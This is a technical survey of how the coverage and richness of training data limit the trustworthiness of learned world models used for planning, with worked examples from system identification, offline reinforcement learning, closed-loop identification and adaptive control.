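# Training data coverage and the trustworthiness of learned world models used for planning

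## What a learned world model is and how planners use one

A world model is a function that predicts the next state or observation of an environment from the current one and an action. A learned world model learns to make these predictions from recorded data instead of using equations written by an engineer. A machine can use the model to compare actions before taking any of them. Engineers have long built models of machines and industrial processes from measurements of their inputs and outputs, a practice called system identification. The phrase "world model" comes from artificial intelligence. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn to act entirely inside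 a simulation generated by a neural network. Robots, driving systems and language-model agents that browse the web now use learned world models.

A planner is any procedure that chooses actions by optimizing over a world model's predictions. To find a good action, it has to use the model to predict the outcomes of many actions, including some that do not appear in the training data.

### The vocabulary, with a robot and a block

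In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) studied a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table until it covers an outline. The *state* is the current information needed to predict what comes next. Here it is eight numbers: the position and velocity of the pusher, the position of the block, and the sine and cosine of the block's angle. An *action* is the command for one time step, here a small movement of the pusher, and the robot issues ten a second. A *transition* is one recorded step, which consists of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. Pandya's 206 demonstrations contain 25,444 transitions.

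A *reward* is a number that scores each step. For the block, it could be the negative of the distance between the block's corners and the outline's corners, so that closer is better. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in the recordings, whether a person, a controller or another program. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a sequence of steps, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in that sum. Many methods shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

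The planner often cannot observe the full state, for instance when the arm hides the block from the camera. The model then predicts from the history of observations and actions, or from a compressed summary of that history called a latent representation. Some models predict images or text, and others predict only the next latent representation. The argument about training data applies to both kinds of model.

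### Fitting a model, and what the usual test leaves out

In the simplest case the environment is linear: sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ + wₜ, where s is the state, a the action, w random noise, and A and B are unknown matrices. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* how to estimate A and B by least squares, which chooses the matrices that minimize the sum of squared one-step prediction errors over the recorded transitions. If the environment is not linear, a neural network can replace the matrices. If the model outputs a probability distribution over next states instead of a single guess, the usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that give the recorded outcomes the highest probability. To look further ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. The resulting sequence is called a *rollout*, and an error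 in an early step carries over into later ones.

The usual way to check such a model is to hold out some of the recordings, fit the model to the rest, and measure its average error on the held-out part. This tests whether the model has merely memorized its data. But the held-out recordings come from the same behaviour policy as the others, so the error doesn't reflect how well the model predicts the results of actions missing from the recordings. For example, if every demonstrator pushed the block from its left side, two models that agreed perfectly about pushes from the left would have identical held-out errors, even if they disagreed completely about pushes from the right.

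Pandya's experiment measured this by comparing two sets of models. The first learned from the demonstrations alone. The second, with the same starting parameters and number of training updates, also learned from simulated "branches", which start from a recorded state and then follow randomly altered actions. The two sets were about equally accurate on held-out demonstrations, with mean squared errors of 0.011 and 0.012 in units of the data's variance, so a typical miss was about a tenth of a standard deviation. After ten steps of random actions, the demonstration-only models misplaced the block by 14.8 pixels, while the models also trained on branches misplaced it by 7.1. On average, the demonstration-only models did slightly worse than a guess that the robot had done nothing.

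The planner's results followed the second test. With the demonstration-only models, the better of Pandya's two search methods covered 43.8% of the target on average, well below the 72.1% that the same networks reached by imitating the demonstrators without planning. With the branch-trained models, the same search reached 78.4%. A separate policy trained only to imitate covered about as much (78.3%), but the planner finished the task more often, in about 33% of attempts against 23%. The branches added new states as well as new actions, so the experiment cannot show which helped more.

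A model with low prediction error can still produce bad plans, and missing data may not be the only reason. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AD-WM* that models are trained to predict what did happen, while planning requires distinguishing between several things that could happen from the same state. They changed the training objective so that predictions had to preserve information about the action, and a Franka robot arm's success rate at picking up and placing objects rose from 42.2% to 71.1%. A training objective can therefore waste information in the data, but no objective can supply information about actions whose effects neither the recordings nor the model's built-in assumptions reveal.

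### How planners use the predictions

Most robot planners use model-predictive control, which means they search again at every step. They sample many action sequences, roll each one out in the model, score the predicted results, execute only the first action of the best sequence, observe the result, and repeat. Pandya's planner compares 256 sequences of 12 actions each, so it looks 1.2 seconds ahead. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a project at Meta, gives the robot a photograph of the goal instead of a reward, and the best sequence is the one whose predicted final representation is closest to the photograph's. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which draws sequences from a bell curve, keeps the best few, fits a new bell curve to those, and repeats. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes the same procedure for a family of models trained on data from many kinds of robot.

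Frequent replanning helps because each new observation replaces a prediction with a fact, but the next search still relies on the same faulty model. Instead of sampling, some planners adjust the actions by following the gradient of the predicted score. By default, neither method keeps the search near recorded behaviour. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) attributes large prediction errors in models trained on expert recordings to action sequences that the optimizer proposes but the experts never used. When such an error makes a sequence's predicted score too high, the planner tends to select that sequence, which is known as model exploitation.

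A planner can also do its searching in advance by using the model to train a policy. The policy acts, the model predicts the next state, a reward function scores it, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn a higher predicted return. After enough rollouts, the policy can choose actions without searching, which makes decisions fast. Training in the model also saves wear on real machines. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that the policy may still carry the model's biases even if it never uses the model again. For example, if a block slides too easily in the model, a robot trained there will push the real block too gently.

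For language-model agents, the predictions are text. An agent that shops on a website might consider three buttons, ask a language model what page each would lead to, and click the one with the best predicted page. This model may be a general one with a few examples in its prompt, or one that developers have trained further on records of agents at work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested a narrow form of this in a simulated shop where checking out permanently ends the episode. Before each checkout, the agent asked the model to predict the result and went ahead only if the prediction was success. All seven agents they tested completed more tasks with this check than without it. A language model's training data usually include a great deal of text about shops and are far broader than a robot's log, but they may contain few examples of what this particular shop does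 after this particular click.

### Missing knowledge and chance

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is partly random or because the predictor lacks information that affects the outcome. In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) analysed recordings of a robot that made the same push on a block 2,000 times in a row on each of several surfaces. The block's final position varied widely, mostly because friction depended on the direction in which the block slid over the surface, and the robot had not returned the block to exactly the same angle before each push. Once Ma and Rodriguez took the starting angle into account, the outcome was almost deterministic.

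*Aleatoric* uncertainty is the randomness that remains when the model knows everything its state description allows it to know. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as an unmeasured friction coefficient. Where one ends and the other begins depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die, whose roll is random only in a description that ignores the details of the throw. Similarly, the 2,000 pushes are noisy for a model without the starting angle and nearly predictable for a model with it. The amount of noise also varies with the kind of push. *A probabilistic data-driven model for planar pushing* (2017) repeated each push in a grid 100 times to measure how the spread of outcomes changed with the angle and the point of contact. A wide spread in a model's predictions may therefore correctly reflect how much the outcomes of that kind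 of push vary, rather than a lack of data.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that goes away with more data, is wrong unless it specifies which data. The proof uses an abstract example that can be adapted to the table. Suppose the right half of the table is equally likely to be sticky or slippery, and every recorded push takes place on the left half, where the surface is the same in both cases. A million more pushes on the left would not change the odds for the right half, but one push on the right may reveal which surface it has. If a small fraction of the recordings does come from the unfamiliar side, the number of recordings needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. A very large log can therefore give a model almost no information about the region a planner would enter.

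The distinction affects what a planner should do. If the outcome of a push is random, the planner can average over the possible outcomes and accept the risk. If nobody knows how the surface behaves, the average itself is in doubt. Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, add that acting on the system can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty, so an exploratory push can be worthwhile only when knowledge is missing.

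### One concern under three names

Researchers in separate fields have studied the gap between recorded and planned actions, mostly using their own terms. In system identification, the term is *excitation*. *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues, 2025) defines a signal w as persistently exciting if, in every time window of some fixed length, the sum of the products wₜwₜᵀ (a Gram matrix) is at least αI for some positive number α. This means that the signal keeps varying by at least some minimum amount in every direction.

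Researchers use the term *coverage* in offline reinforcement learning, which looks for a good policy using a fixed set of recordings, without further trials. One version has nearly the same formula. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, defines feature coverage as a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ, where φ is a vector that describes a state and an action. Other versions use the ratio of how often a policy would visit each state and action to how often the data contain it. The largest such ratio is the concentrability coefficient. Research on language-model agents has no settled formula yet. Li and colleagues write of "behavioral coverage" and the diversity of agent behaviour, and they test for it by training a model on the records of several agents, then having unfamiliar agents use it.

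| Research tradition | Usual term | What the data should contain | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | Excitation | Inputs that vary in every direction the model has to learn | Smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Coverage | The states and actions that a good policy would visit | Smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance, or a ratio of visit frequencies |
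| Language-model agents | Behavioural coverage, diversity of agent behaviour | Records of many agents, including weak ones and failed attempts | Trials with agents that are absent from the training data |

Excitation concerns what a model can learn at all, whereas the ratios used in offline reinforcement learning measure whether the data are good enough for one particular policy. A log can be too poor to identify the whole system and still be good enough for a plan that stays close to the logged data.

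Planning with a learned model therefore raises two questions. Given the data, for which states and actions are the model's predictions trustworthy? How can the planner detect, during a search, that a plan has left that region? For linear systems, the first question has a fairly exact answer, which starts from the inputs.

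## How the richness of past inputs limits what a model can learn

An engineer wants to predict how far a robot will turn in the next second. The robot steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds, and the engineer has 100 recordings of it driving almost straight. The left wheel always ran at speed 1, while the right wheel ran at 1.1 in half the recordings and 0.9 in the rest. The recordings contain plenty of information about small steering corrections but much less about turning on the spot, where the wheels run at 1 and −1. For a linear model, the engineer can calculate how much less.

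### Least squares and the Gram matrix

Suppose that each recorded outcome follows

yₜ = θᵀφₜ + wₜ.

Here yₜ is the number to predict, φₜ (the *regressor*) is the list of numbers used to predict it, θ is a list of unknown coefficients, and wₜ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². For the robot, y is the turn and φ contains the two wheel speeds. For the linear system sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ + wₜ, φ contains the state and the action. Each coordinate of the next state has its own θ, which is one row of A and B placed side by side, but all the coordinates share the same regressor.

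The least-squares estimate θ̂ minimizes Σ(yₜ − θ̂ᵀφₜ)², so setting the derivative to zero gives

Vθ̂ = Σφₜyₜ, with V = Σφₜφₜᵀ.

V is the Gram matrix. If it has an inverse, then θ̂ = V⁻¹Σφₜyₜ, and substituting the formula for yₜ leaves

θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹Σφₜwₜ.

The error therefore comes entirely from the noise, and V⁻¹ determines how strongly the noise affects each coefficient. Suppose that the engineer fixes the regressors in advance and that the noise terms are independent. Then Σφₜwₜ has covariance σ²V, so θ̂ has covariance V⁻¹(σ²V)V⁻¹ = σ²V⁻¹. For a new regressor q, called a query, the model predicts θ̂ᵀq, and the variance of its error is

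σ² qᵀV⁻¹q.

The square root of this number is the standard error of the prediction. It measures only epistemic uncertainty and leaves out the fresh noise that the outcome will also contain.

The eigenvalues of V show where the standard error is large. For any unit vector v, vᵀVv is the sum of the regressors' squared components along v. The eigenvectors vᵢ of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is that sum along vᵢ. Then qᵀV⁻¹q = Σ(vᵢᵀq)²/λᵢ. If the regressors have only small components along an eigenvector, its eigenvalue is small, and any query q with a sizeable component along it has a large standard error.

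### Driving straight and turning on the spot

For the robot, V has rows (100, 100) and (100, 101), and V⁻¹ has rows (1.01, −1) and (−1, 1). Its standard errors at four queries are:

| Wheel speeds | Movement | qᵀV⁻¹q | Standard error, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Straight ahead | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1.1) | A recorded correction | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| (1, 0) | Pivoting on a stopped wheel | 1.01 | 1.00 |
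| (1, −1) | Turning on the spot | 4.01 | 2.00 |

The model is twenty times worse at turning on the spot than at driving straight. V has an eigenvalue of about 200 for the direction in which both wheels speed up together and an eigenvalue of about 0.5 for the direction in which one speeds up and the other slows down.

Held-out recordings would again fail to reveal the problem, because the model's expected squared error on them is 1.02σ², and even a model with perfect coefficients would score 1.00σ². Reducing the standard error at (1, −1) to 0.1 would take about 40,000 recordings of the same kind in total, or the original 100 plus 100 of the robot turning on the spot. It barely helps to know that the wheels are identical, so that their coefficients are equal and opposite, because the turn then depends only on the difference between the speeds, and the recorded differences are all small.

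These figures also assume that the robot responds linearly to any wheel speeds. If its tyres skid when it turns on the spot, the true error will be larger than the formula indicates.

### Persistent excitation and Willems' lemma

The robot's regressors contain only actions, which the engineer can choose. In a system with memory, the regressors also contain the state, which depends on earlier actions, so the inputs have to vary enough over time to move the state in every direction too. Control engineers describe this variety by the *order* of persistent excitation.

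For a recording of T inputs a₀, …, a_(T−1), the Hankel matrix H_L(a) has the successive windows of length L as its columns, so the first column holds a₀ to a_(L−1), the second a₁ to a_L, and so on. The input is persistently exciting of order L if the rows of H_L(a) are linearly independent, which means that no weighted sum of L successive inputs, with fixed weights that are not all zero, is zero throughout the recording. A constant input has order 1, because the difference between successive values is always zero. A sine wave has order 2, because each value is a fixed combination of the two before it. Independent random inputs almost always reach the highest order that the length of the recording allows. With m inputs at each step, order L requires at least (m + 1)L − 1 steps.

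In 2005 Jan Willems and co-workers proved a result about such inputs that engineers now call the fundamental lemma. As van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, summarize it, one trajectory with a persistently exciting input is roughly enough to generate every possible trajectory of a linear system. More exactly, suppose that the system has n state variables, that the inputs can steer it to any state, that there is no noise, and that the recorded input is persistently exciting of order n + L. Let y be the recorded outputs. Then a sequence of L inputs ā and L outputs ȳ is possible for the system if and only if some list of weights g satisfies

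H_L(a)g = ā and H_L(y)g = ȳ.

Every possible behaviour of length L is thus a weighted sum of recorded windows. A planner can therefore predict without estimating A and B, by finding weights that reproduce the latest observations and the proposed actions. The same weights give the future outputs if the latest observations are enough to determine the current state.

If the recording includes the full state, order n + 1 is enough to determine A and B exactly. For a system with eight state variables and two inputs, that takes at least 26 steps.

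However, the lemma gives a yes-or-no condition, and real recordings contain noise. Without noise, two recordings of the robot, one of each kind, would be enough to determine both wheel coefficients and predict turning on the spot perfectly. With noise, the smallest eigenvalue has to be large, not just nonzero.

### How error falls with the length of the recording

The variance formula treated the regressors as fixed. In a system with memory this is not quite right, because noise at one step changes the state and so becomes part of later regressors. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, review a body of theory that handles this dependence for recordings of finite length. It starts by splitting the error into two factors:

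‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ ‖(Σwₜφₜᵀ)V^(−1/2)‖ × 1/√λ_min(V).

Here θ contains all the rows of A and B, and λ_min(V) is the smallest eigenvalue of V. The first factor contains the noise. Large regressors increase both the sum and V, so their effects nearly cancel and this factor grows at most logarithmically. The second factor depends only on how rich the data are. If the smallest eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of steps T, the error falls as 1/√T, apart from logarithmic terms. Halving the error then takes about four times as much data. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy is also proportional to the number of state variables and inputs, and inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio.

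The bound applies only after a minimum number of steps, called the *burn-in time*. Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2023), in *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification*, relate this to persistent excitation. The burn-in time corresponds to having enough data to identify the system if there were no noise.

The assumptions are strong. In the version that Tsiamis and colleagues derive, the system is linear, the engineer measures the whole state without error, and the noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and disturbs every state variable directly. The inputs are independent Gaussian noise, which rules out recordings in which a controller computed each action from the state. No eigenvalue of A may exceed 1 in magnitude, so the state cannot grow exponentially by itself. Some of these conditions can be weakened, for example by letting noise and inputs reach some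 state variables only through others.

A system's behaviour also affects how rich its data are. In the one-variable system sₜ₊₁ = αsₜ + wₜ, for α between −1 and 1, the variance of the estimate of α is about (1 − α²)/T for long recordings. That is 0.99/T when α is 0.1, and 0.19/T when it is 0.9. Disturbances fade more slowly when α is 0.9, so the state varies more and each step gives more information about α.

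Bounds of this kind tend to have large constants and depend on properties of the unknown system. To judge an actual recording, Tsiamis and colleagues suggest a *confidence ellipsoid*, a region around the estimate that contains the true coefficients with a chosen probability. It is wider in poorly excited directions. With that probability, the prediction error is at most √(r qᵀV⁻¹q) for every query at once, where V now includes a small added term that guarantees an inverse. The radius r depends on the noise level and the recording. The earlier formula therefore still holds for systems with memory, but with a larger multiplier, and an engineer who knows a limit on the noise can compute everything in it.

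Tsiamis and colleagues report that least squares is nearly optimal for fully observed linear systems, because some of these systems are about equally hard to identify with any method.

### Data that are sufficient for one task and not for another

A planner may not need to identify the whole system. Van Waarde and colleagues consider the set of all systems that could have produced a given recording. They call the data *informative* for a control task if one controller achieves the task for every system in the set. The controller has to work for all of them because we can't tell from the recording which one is real. Their analysis assumes noise-free data.

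One of their examples has two state variables, x and z, and one action, a. At each step x becomes 1.5x + a, and z becomes x + 0.5z, so without control x grows by half every step. The two-step recording starts at (1, 0). An action of −1 leads to (0.5, 1), and a second leads to (−0.25, 1). This gives four equations for the six unknown numbers in A and B, so infinitely many systems fit the data. Yet the rule a = −x − 0.5z brings the state to zero in every one of these systems, shrinking it by about 13% per step in the long run.

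The rule works because it only combines recorded behaviour. It chooses −1 at both recorded states, as in the recording. Any other state is a weighted sum of those two, and the rule chooses the same weighted sum of the recorded actions there. Because the system is linear, the next state is also the same weighted sum of the recorded next states, so the unknown parts of A and B cancel out.

Van Waarde and colleagues prove a different result for finding the *best* controller. In linear quadratic regulation, the goal is to bring the state to zero while minimizing a weighted sum of squared states and squared actions over time. The data are informative for this task only if they identify the system completely, apart from a degenerate case in which doing nothing is optimal. The two-step recording, for example, also fits a system with B = 0, where the action has no effect and the state shrinks on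 its own. Doing nothing is optimal in that system but lets x grow without limit in the real one, so no controller can be optimal for both.

A planner that searches for the best action faces the second kind of task. It could rely on weaker data if it accepted a good enough plan assembled from recorded behaviour. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023), a survey, makes the same distinction and also covers noisy data. With noisy data, the possible systems include all those that could have produced the recording with noise below a given limit, so allowing more noise leaves more systems for the controller to handle.

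### Nonlinear systems

Recordings of nearly straight driving contain information about turning on the spot only because the system is linear. For nonlinear systems, some other assumption has to connect the recorded states and actions with those that were not recorded. Recent work covers three such assumptions.

The weakest of these is that the system is *control-affine*, meaning that at any one state the response is linear in the action, plus a constant. It has the form g(s) + G(s)a, where g and G can change from state to state. Many robots and vehicles are control-affine. In *Excitation of Control-Affine Systems and Koopman Error Bounds*, Schmitz, Bold and colleagues (2025) consider N recorded actions at a single state, with a disturbance of at most r in each outcome. They prove that no estimated coefficient is wrong by more than r√N/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of the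 matrix with columns (1, aⱼ), or equivalently the square root of the Gram matrix's smallest eigenvalue. The factor √N/σ_min cannot be less than 1. The wheel recordings have this form, with the left wheel's constant speed as the 1, and their factor is about 14. If the right wheel had run at 1 and −1 equally often, the factor would have been 1. Even then, more data would not bring the bound below r, because a disturbance that is bounded but not random may push every outcome the same way.

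This result covers only one state. A recording from a nearby state also helps, but it adds a disturbance proportional to the distance, so a model of a whole region needs data near every state in it. The control-affine assumption mainly reduces the number of actions that must be recorded at each state. With m inputs, m + 1 well-chosen actions are enough. For example, a grid with ten points along each of eight state dimensions has 100 million states. With two inputs, a control-affine model would need 300 million recordings, while a model that also needed ten points along each action dimension would need ten billion.

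*Bilinear* systems have far fewer unknowns. Their next state is a sum of terms in the state, terms in the action, and products of the two, with fixed coefficients, so data from one part of the state space constrain predictions in another. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, give the example of a capacitor charging through a variable resistor, where the effect of adjusting the resistor depends on the capacitor's present voltage. They split the least-squares error as in the linear case and expect the same 1/√T rate under suitable conditions. The smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix again has to grow with T, and they prove that it does for a broad class of random regressors, including some that occasionally take very large values.

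Bilinear systems are harder to learn than linear ones in several ways, though. Whether a bilinear system is stable can depend on the inputs. If the state is hidden, the model has to predict from past inputs and their products, and the number of products grows quickly with the length of the history. With two inputs and a history of six steps, a linear model has 12 regressors and the bilinear model of Sattar and colleagues has 244. Researchers also know much less about the minimum amount of data needed to learn a bilinear system.

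Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, study systems of the form sₜ₊₁ = Θφ(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ, where the engineer knows the nonlinear functions in φ and has to estimate only the coefficients Θ. They assume that these functions are *real-analytic*, meaning that each equals a power series near every point, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. An analytic function that is zero throughout some small region is zero everywhere, so no combination of the functions in φ can be zero throughout the region the data cover but nonzero outside it. They prove that random inputs are enough to identify such systems, with error falling as 1/√T, if the system is stable and the noise and inputs are bounded and not purely discrete. The last condition matters because if the inputs are always π or −π, for example, sin(a) is always zero and its coefficient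 can't be estimated.

Their counterexample shows that smoothness alone is not enough. The next state is θf(s − 4) + a + w, where f(z) is zero for z ≤ 0 and e^(−1/z²) for z > 0. f has derivatives of every order but is not analytic at zero. The state starts at 0, the inputs a are random between −2 and 2, and the noise w is between −1 and 1, so the state never exceeds 3. But θ has no effect until the state exceeds 4, so it cannot be learned from any amount of such data. A planner that can use larger inputs could easily reach the states where θ matters. Unbounded Gaussian noise would eventually push the state above 4. In a related example with many state variables, however, the chance of reaching the informative states in a single step falls exponentially with the number of variables.

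Even for analytic systems, the guarantee can be weak in practice. The error bound contains constants that measure how well the data excite φ. Musavi and colleagues prove that these constants are positive but give no formula for how small they may be. On a simulated pendulum, least squares needed about 160,000 samples to reduce the relative error to 0.0001. A method that used a known limit on the noise to exclude impossible parameter values reached a similar precision with about 3,500 samples, but took about sixteen times as long to compute.

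### Why the guarantees do not extend to neural networks

No comparable guarantee exists for a general neural network. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so there is no single Gram matrix whose smallest eigenvalue limits the error. Musavi and colleagues' theorem can apply to a network with the smooth activation function GELU, but only if training adjusts just the last layer. The earlier layers then serve as the known functions in φ, and some choice of last-layer weights must describe the real system exactly.

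The deeper obstacle is flexibility, because a large enough network can fit every recorded transition and still predict almost anything at a state and action far from all of them. In the terms of van Waarde and colleagues, the set of models that fit the data includes models that make contradictory predictions for the same state and action.

Researchers can still prove guarantees about a model's predictions on data like its training data. Petreczky, Leth and colleagues (2026), in *From PAC bounds on the generalization error to PAC bounds*, do so for stable nonlinear models with bounded data, including some recurrent neural networks. For N recorded steps, the difference between a model's average error on the recording and its expected error on new data from the same source shrinks roughly as 1/√N. They need further assumptions, including persistent excitation, to show that the learned model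 is close to the real system, which matters when a controller changes the inputs. They derive such bounds only for linear and bilinear systems. The error in the parameters also shrinks more slowly than for least squares, and halving it takes about sixteen times as much data.

Any model's error away from its training data can be bounded if there are limits on how fast the real outcome and the model's prediction can change. Suppose that a change of size d in the state and action changes the real outcome by at most Ld and the model's prediction by at most Md. Then the model's error at a distance d from a recorded transition can exceed its error at that transition by at most (L + M)d. An engineer may be able to calculate M from the network's weights, but L has to come from knowledge of the real system, because a finite recording cannot rule out a sudden change between two recorded points.

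## Data recorded while a controller was running

Most logs come from machines that were already under control. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) explain in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* that engineers often cannot switch a controller off for an experiment because of safety or production requirements. The actions in such a log are responses to the states, and a competent controller keeps both within a narrow range. Pelckmans (2010) notes in *System Identification, Lecture 8* that good control keeps deviations small with limited effort, whereas identification needs inputs with a lot of energy. A long and accurate log of competent control can therefore lack the range of states and actions that a planner's model needs to learn from.

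### A log that fits infinitely many models

A cart stands x centimetres from a mark, and a motor command u moves it to

x′ = ax + bu, with a = 1 and b = 0.5.

(Here u is the action, as is standard in control engineering, and a is a coefficient.) The cart stays still without a command, and a command of one unit moves it half a centimetre. Throughout the log, the controller applied u = −x, which halved the distance at every step.

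Substituting u = −x gives x′ = (a − b)x = 0.5x, so we can learn only that a − b = 0.5 from the log. A model with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 fits every transition exactly, including the held-out ones. In this model, the motor is weak and the cart rolls 40% of the way back to the mark by itself. To reach the mark in one step, a planner solves 0.6x + 0.1u = 0 and gets u = −6x. But the real motor is five times as strong as the modelled one, so the cart overshoots to x − 3x = −2x. If the planner keeps using this model, the cart's distance from the mark doubles at every step.

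Other models fit the log equally well, with different results:

| Model (a, b) | Recommended action | Predicted next state | Real next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.1) | −6x | 0 | −2x |
| (0.75, 0.25) | −3x | 0 | −0.5x |
| (1, 0.5), the real system | −2x | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1) | −1.5x | 0 | 0.25x |

Overestimating the motor's strength is fairly harmless here, because the recommended action moves towards the logged rule u = −x. Underestimating it is dangerous, because planning with any model that has b between 0 and 1/6 makes the cart diverge.

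The regressor is always (x, −x), so the Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. A longer log would not change this, and neither would random bumps to the cart, because the command changes in proportion to the position after every bump. Gustavsson and colleagues note that even knowing the controller's rule does not help, although knowing either a or b would be enough.

In this case the engineer can at least see from the zero eigenvalue that there is a problem. With a more complicated controller, only one model of the order the engineer assumed may fit the log, even though a system of higher order fits just as well. Gustavsson and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the log alone whether the data were sufficient.

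### Four ways to make the system identifiable

The most dependable remedy is to add a test signal r to the command, so that u = −x + r. If r varies independently of everything else, its effect on the cart reveals b. If random noise with standard deviation σ also disturbs each movement, the standard error of b after T steps is about σ/(σ_r√T), where σ_r is the standard deviation of r. A test signal as strong as the noise reduces the error to 0.05 in 400 steps and increases the variance of the cart's position by 25%. A signal a tenth as strong increases the variance by only 0.25% but needs 40,000 steps to reach the same error.

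Gustavsson and colleagues prove that one independent, persistently exciting test signal for each input is enough to identify the system under any linear controller, as long as the loop contains a delay. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extend this in *Non-asymptotic System Identification for Linear Systems with Nonlinear Policies*, showing that independent random noise is enough for a linear system even if the policy is nonlinear or changes over time, provided the states and actions stay bounded. The error again falls as 1/√T. They also cite earlier work arguing that such noise may not be enough to learn a nonlinear system efficiently.

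Methods that fit neural networks also use test signals. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) adds one to the feedback and requires the controlled system to remain stable. In a robot experiment from *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), raising the signal's standard deviation from 10 to 50 pushed the robot visibly further from its intended path.

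Another remedy is to change the controller during the recording. If the cart's controller applies u = −x for half the log and u = −1.5x for the rest, the log gives two equations, a − b = 0.5 and a − 1.5b = 0.25, whose only solution is the real system's values of a and b. Pelckmans proves that any two different gains are enough for such a system. Gustavsson and colleagues show that two suitably chosen linear controllers are enough for a system of any size if it has as many inputs as outputs. Finding two acceptable controllers can be easier than finding one that still performs acceptably when a test signal is added.

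A delay can also help. If the command responds to the cart's previous position, then

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ − bxₜ₋₁ + wₜ.

The noise wₜ prevents successive positions from staying proportional, so least squares can separate a from b. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) gives the exact condition for identifying a system under a fixed linear controller with no test signal. Roughly, the delay or the controller's memory has to be long enough compared with the system's memory, so the engineer needs to know the system's order in advance.

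Finally, the controller may be nonlinear. Suppose the motor cannot accept commands beyond one unit. At x = 2 the command is −1 instead of −2, and the cart moves to 1.5. This step and any ordinary step are together enough to determine both coefficients, but a good controller may never let the cart get that far from the mark.

Feedback can make estimates more accurate when an experiment limits how much the output may vary, because it can leave room for a stronger test signal. With u = −x + r and r as strong as the noise, the variance of the cart's position is 1.67σ². The best controller, u = −2x, would allow a test signal with 2.7 times the variance within the same limit, and so would need only three-eighths as many steps. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that, for a class of first-order systems, the best experiment under such a limit uses feedback. Because computing the best controller requires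 already knowing the system, they suggest starting with a controller that tunes itself.

### Bursting in adaptive control

An adaptive controller updates its model while it runs and computes each action from the latest estimates. A planner whose developers keep refitting its model to recent experience works similarly. An adaptive controller may run smoothly for a long time, oscillate violently for a few moments, and then settle down again, which engineers call *bursting*. Brian Anderson's classic explanation, *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), attributes the bursts to signals that vary too little to keep the estimates correct.

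A simple system from España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, shows the process step by step. The state follows x′ = ax + u + d, where d is a small constant disturbance that the model omits, such as a misaligned actuator. The controller has an estimate â of a and applies u = −âx to bring the state to zero. After each step, it adds xx′/(1 + x²) to the estimate. With e = â − a for the error in the estimate, the state follows

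x′ = −ex + d.

Suppose that the estimate starts out exactly right and d = 0.05:

1. The controller works well, and the state settles at 0.05. The model predicted zero, so the update attributes the difference to a and raises the estimate slightly.
2. The error e keeps growing. The state stays close to d/(1 + e), so it falls from 0.05 towards 0.025. Control improves as the model gets worse.
3. After about 930 steps, e passes 1. Each deviation from the resting point now produces a larger one in the opposite direction, and the state starts to oscillate.
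4. The large states finally provide informative data. Apart from the small effect of d, an update removes a share x²/(1 + x²) of the error, which is less than 0.1% at x = 0.025 but half at x = 1. The estimate quickly improves, the oscillation dies out, and the drift begins again.

Without disturbances, a wrong parameter estimate can be harmless. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, Boyd and Sastry (1986) study a controller that makes a system follow a reference signal specifying the desired behaviour. The tracking error goes to zero even if the estimates never become correct. For N unknown parameters, the estimates are sure to become correct only if the reference signal contains at least N frequencies, where a sine wave counts as two. With k < N frequencies, the estimates approach a set of dimension N − k in which every point gives the desired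 response at those frequencies.

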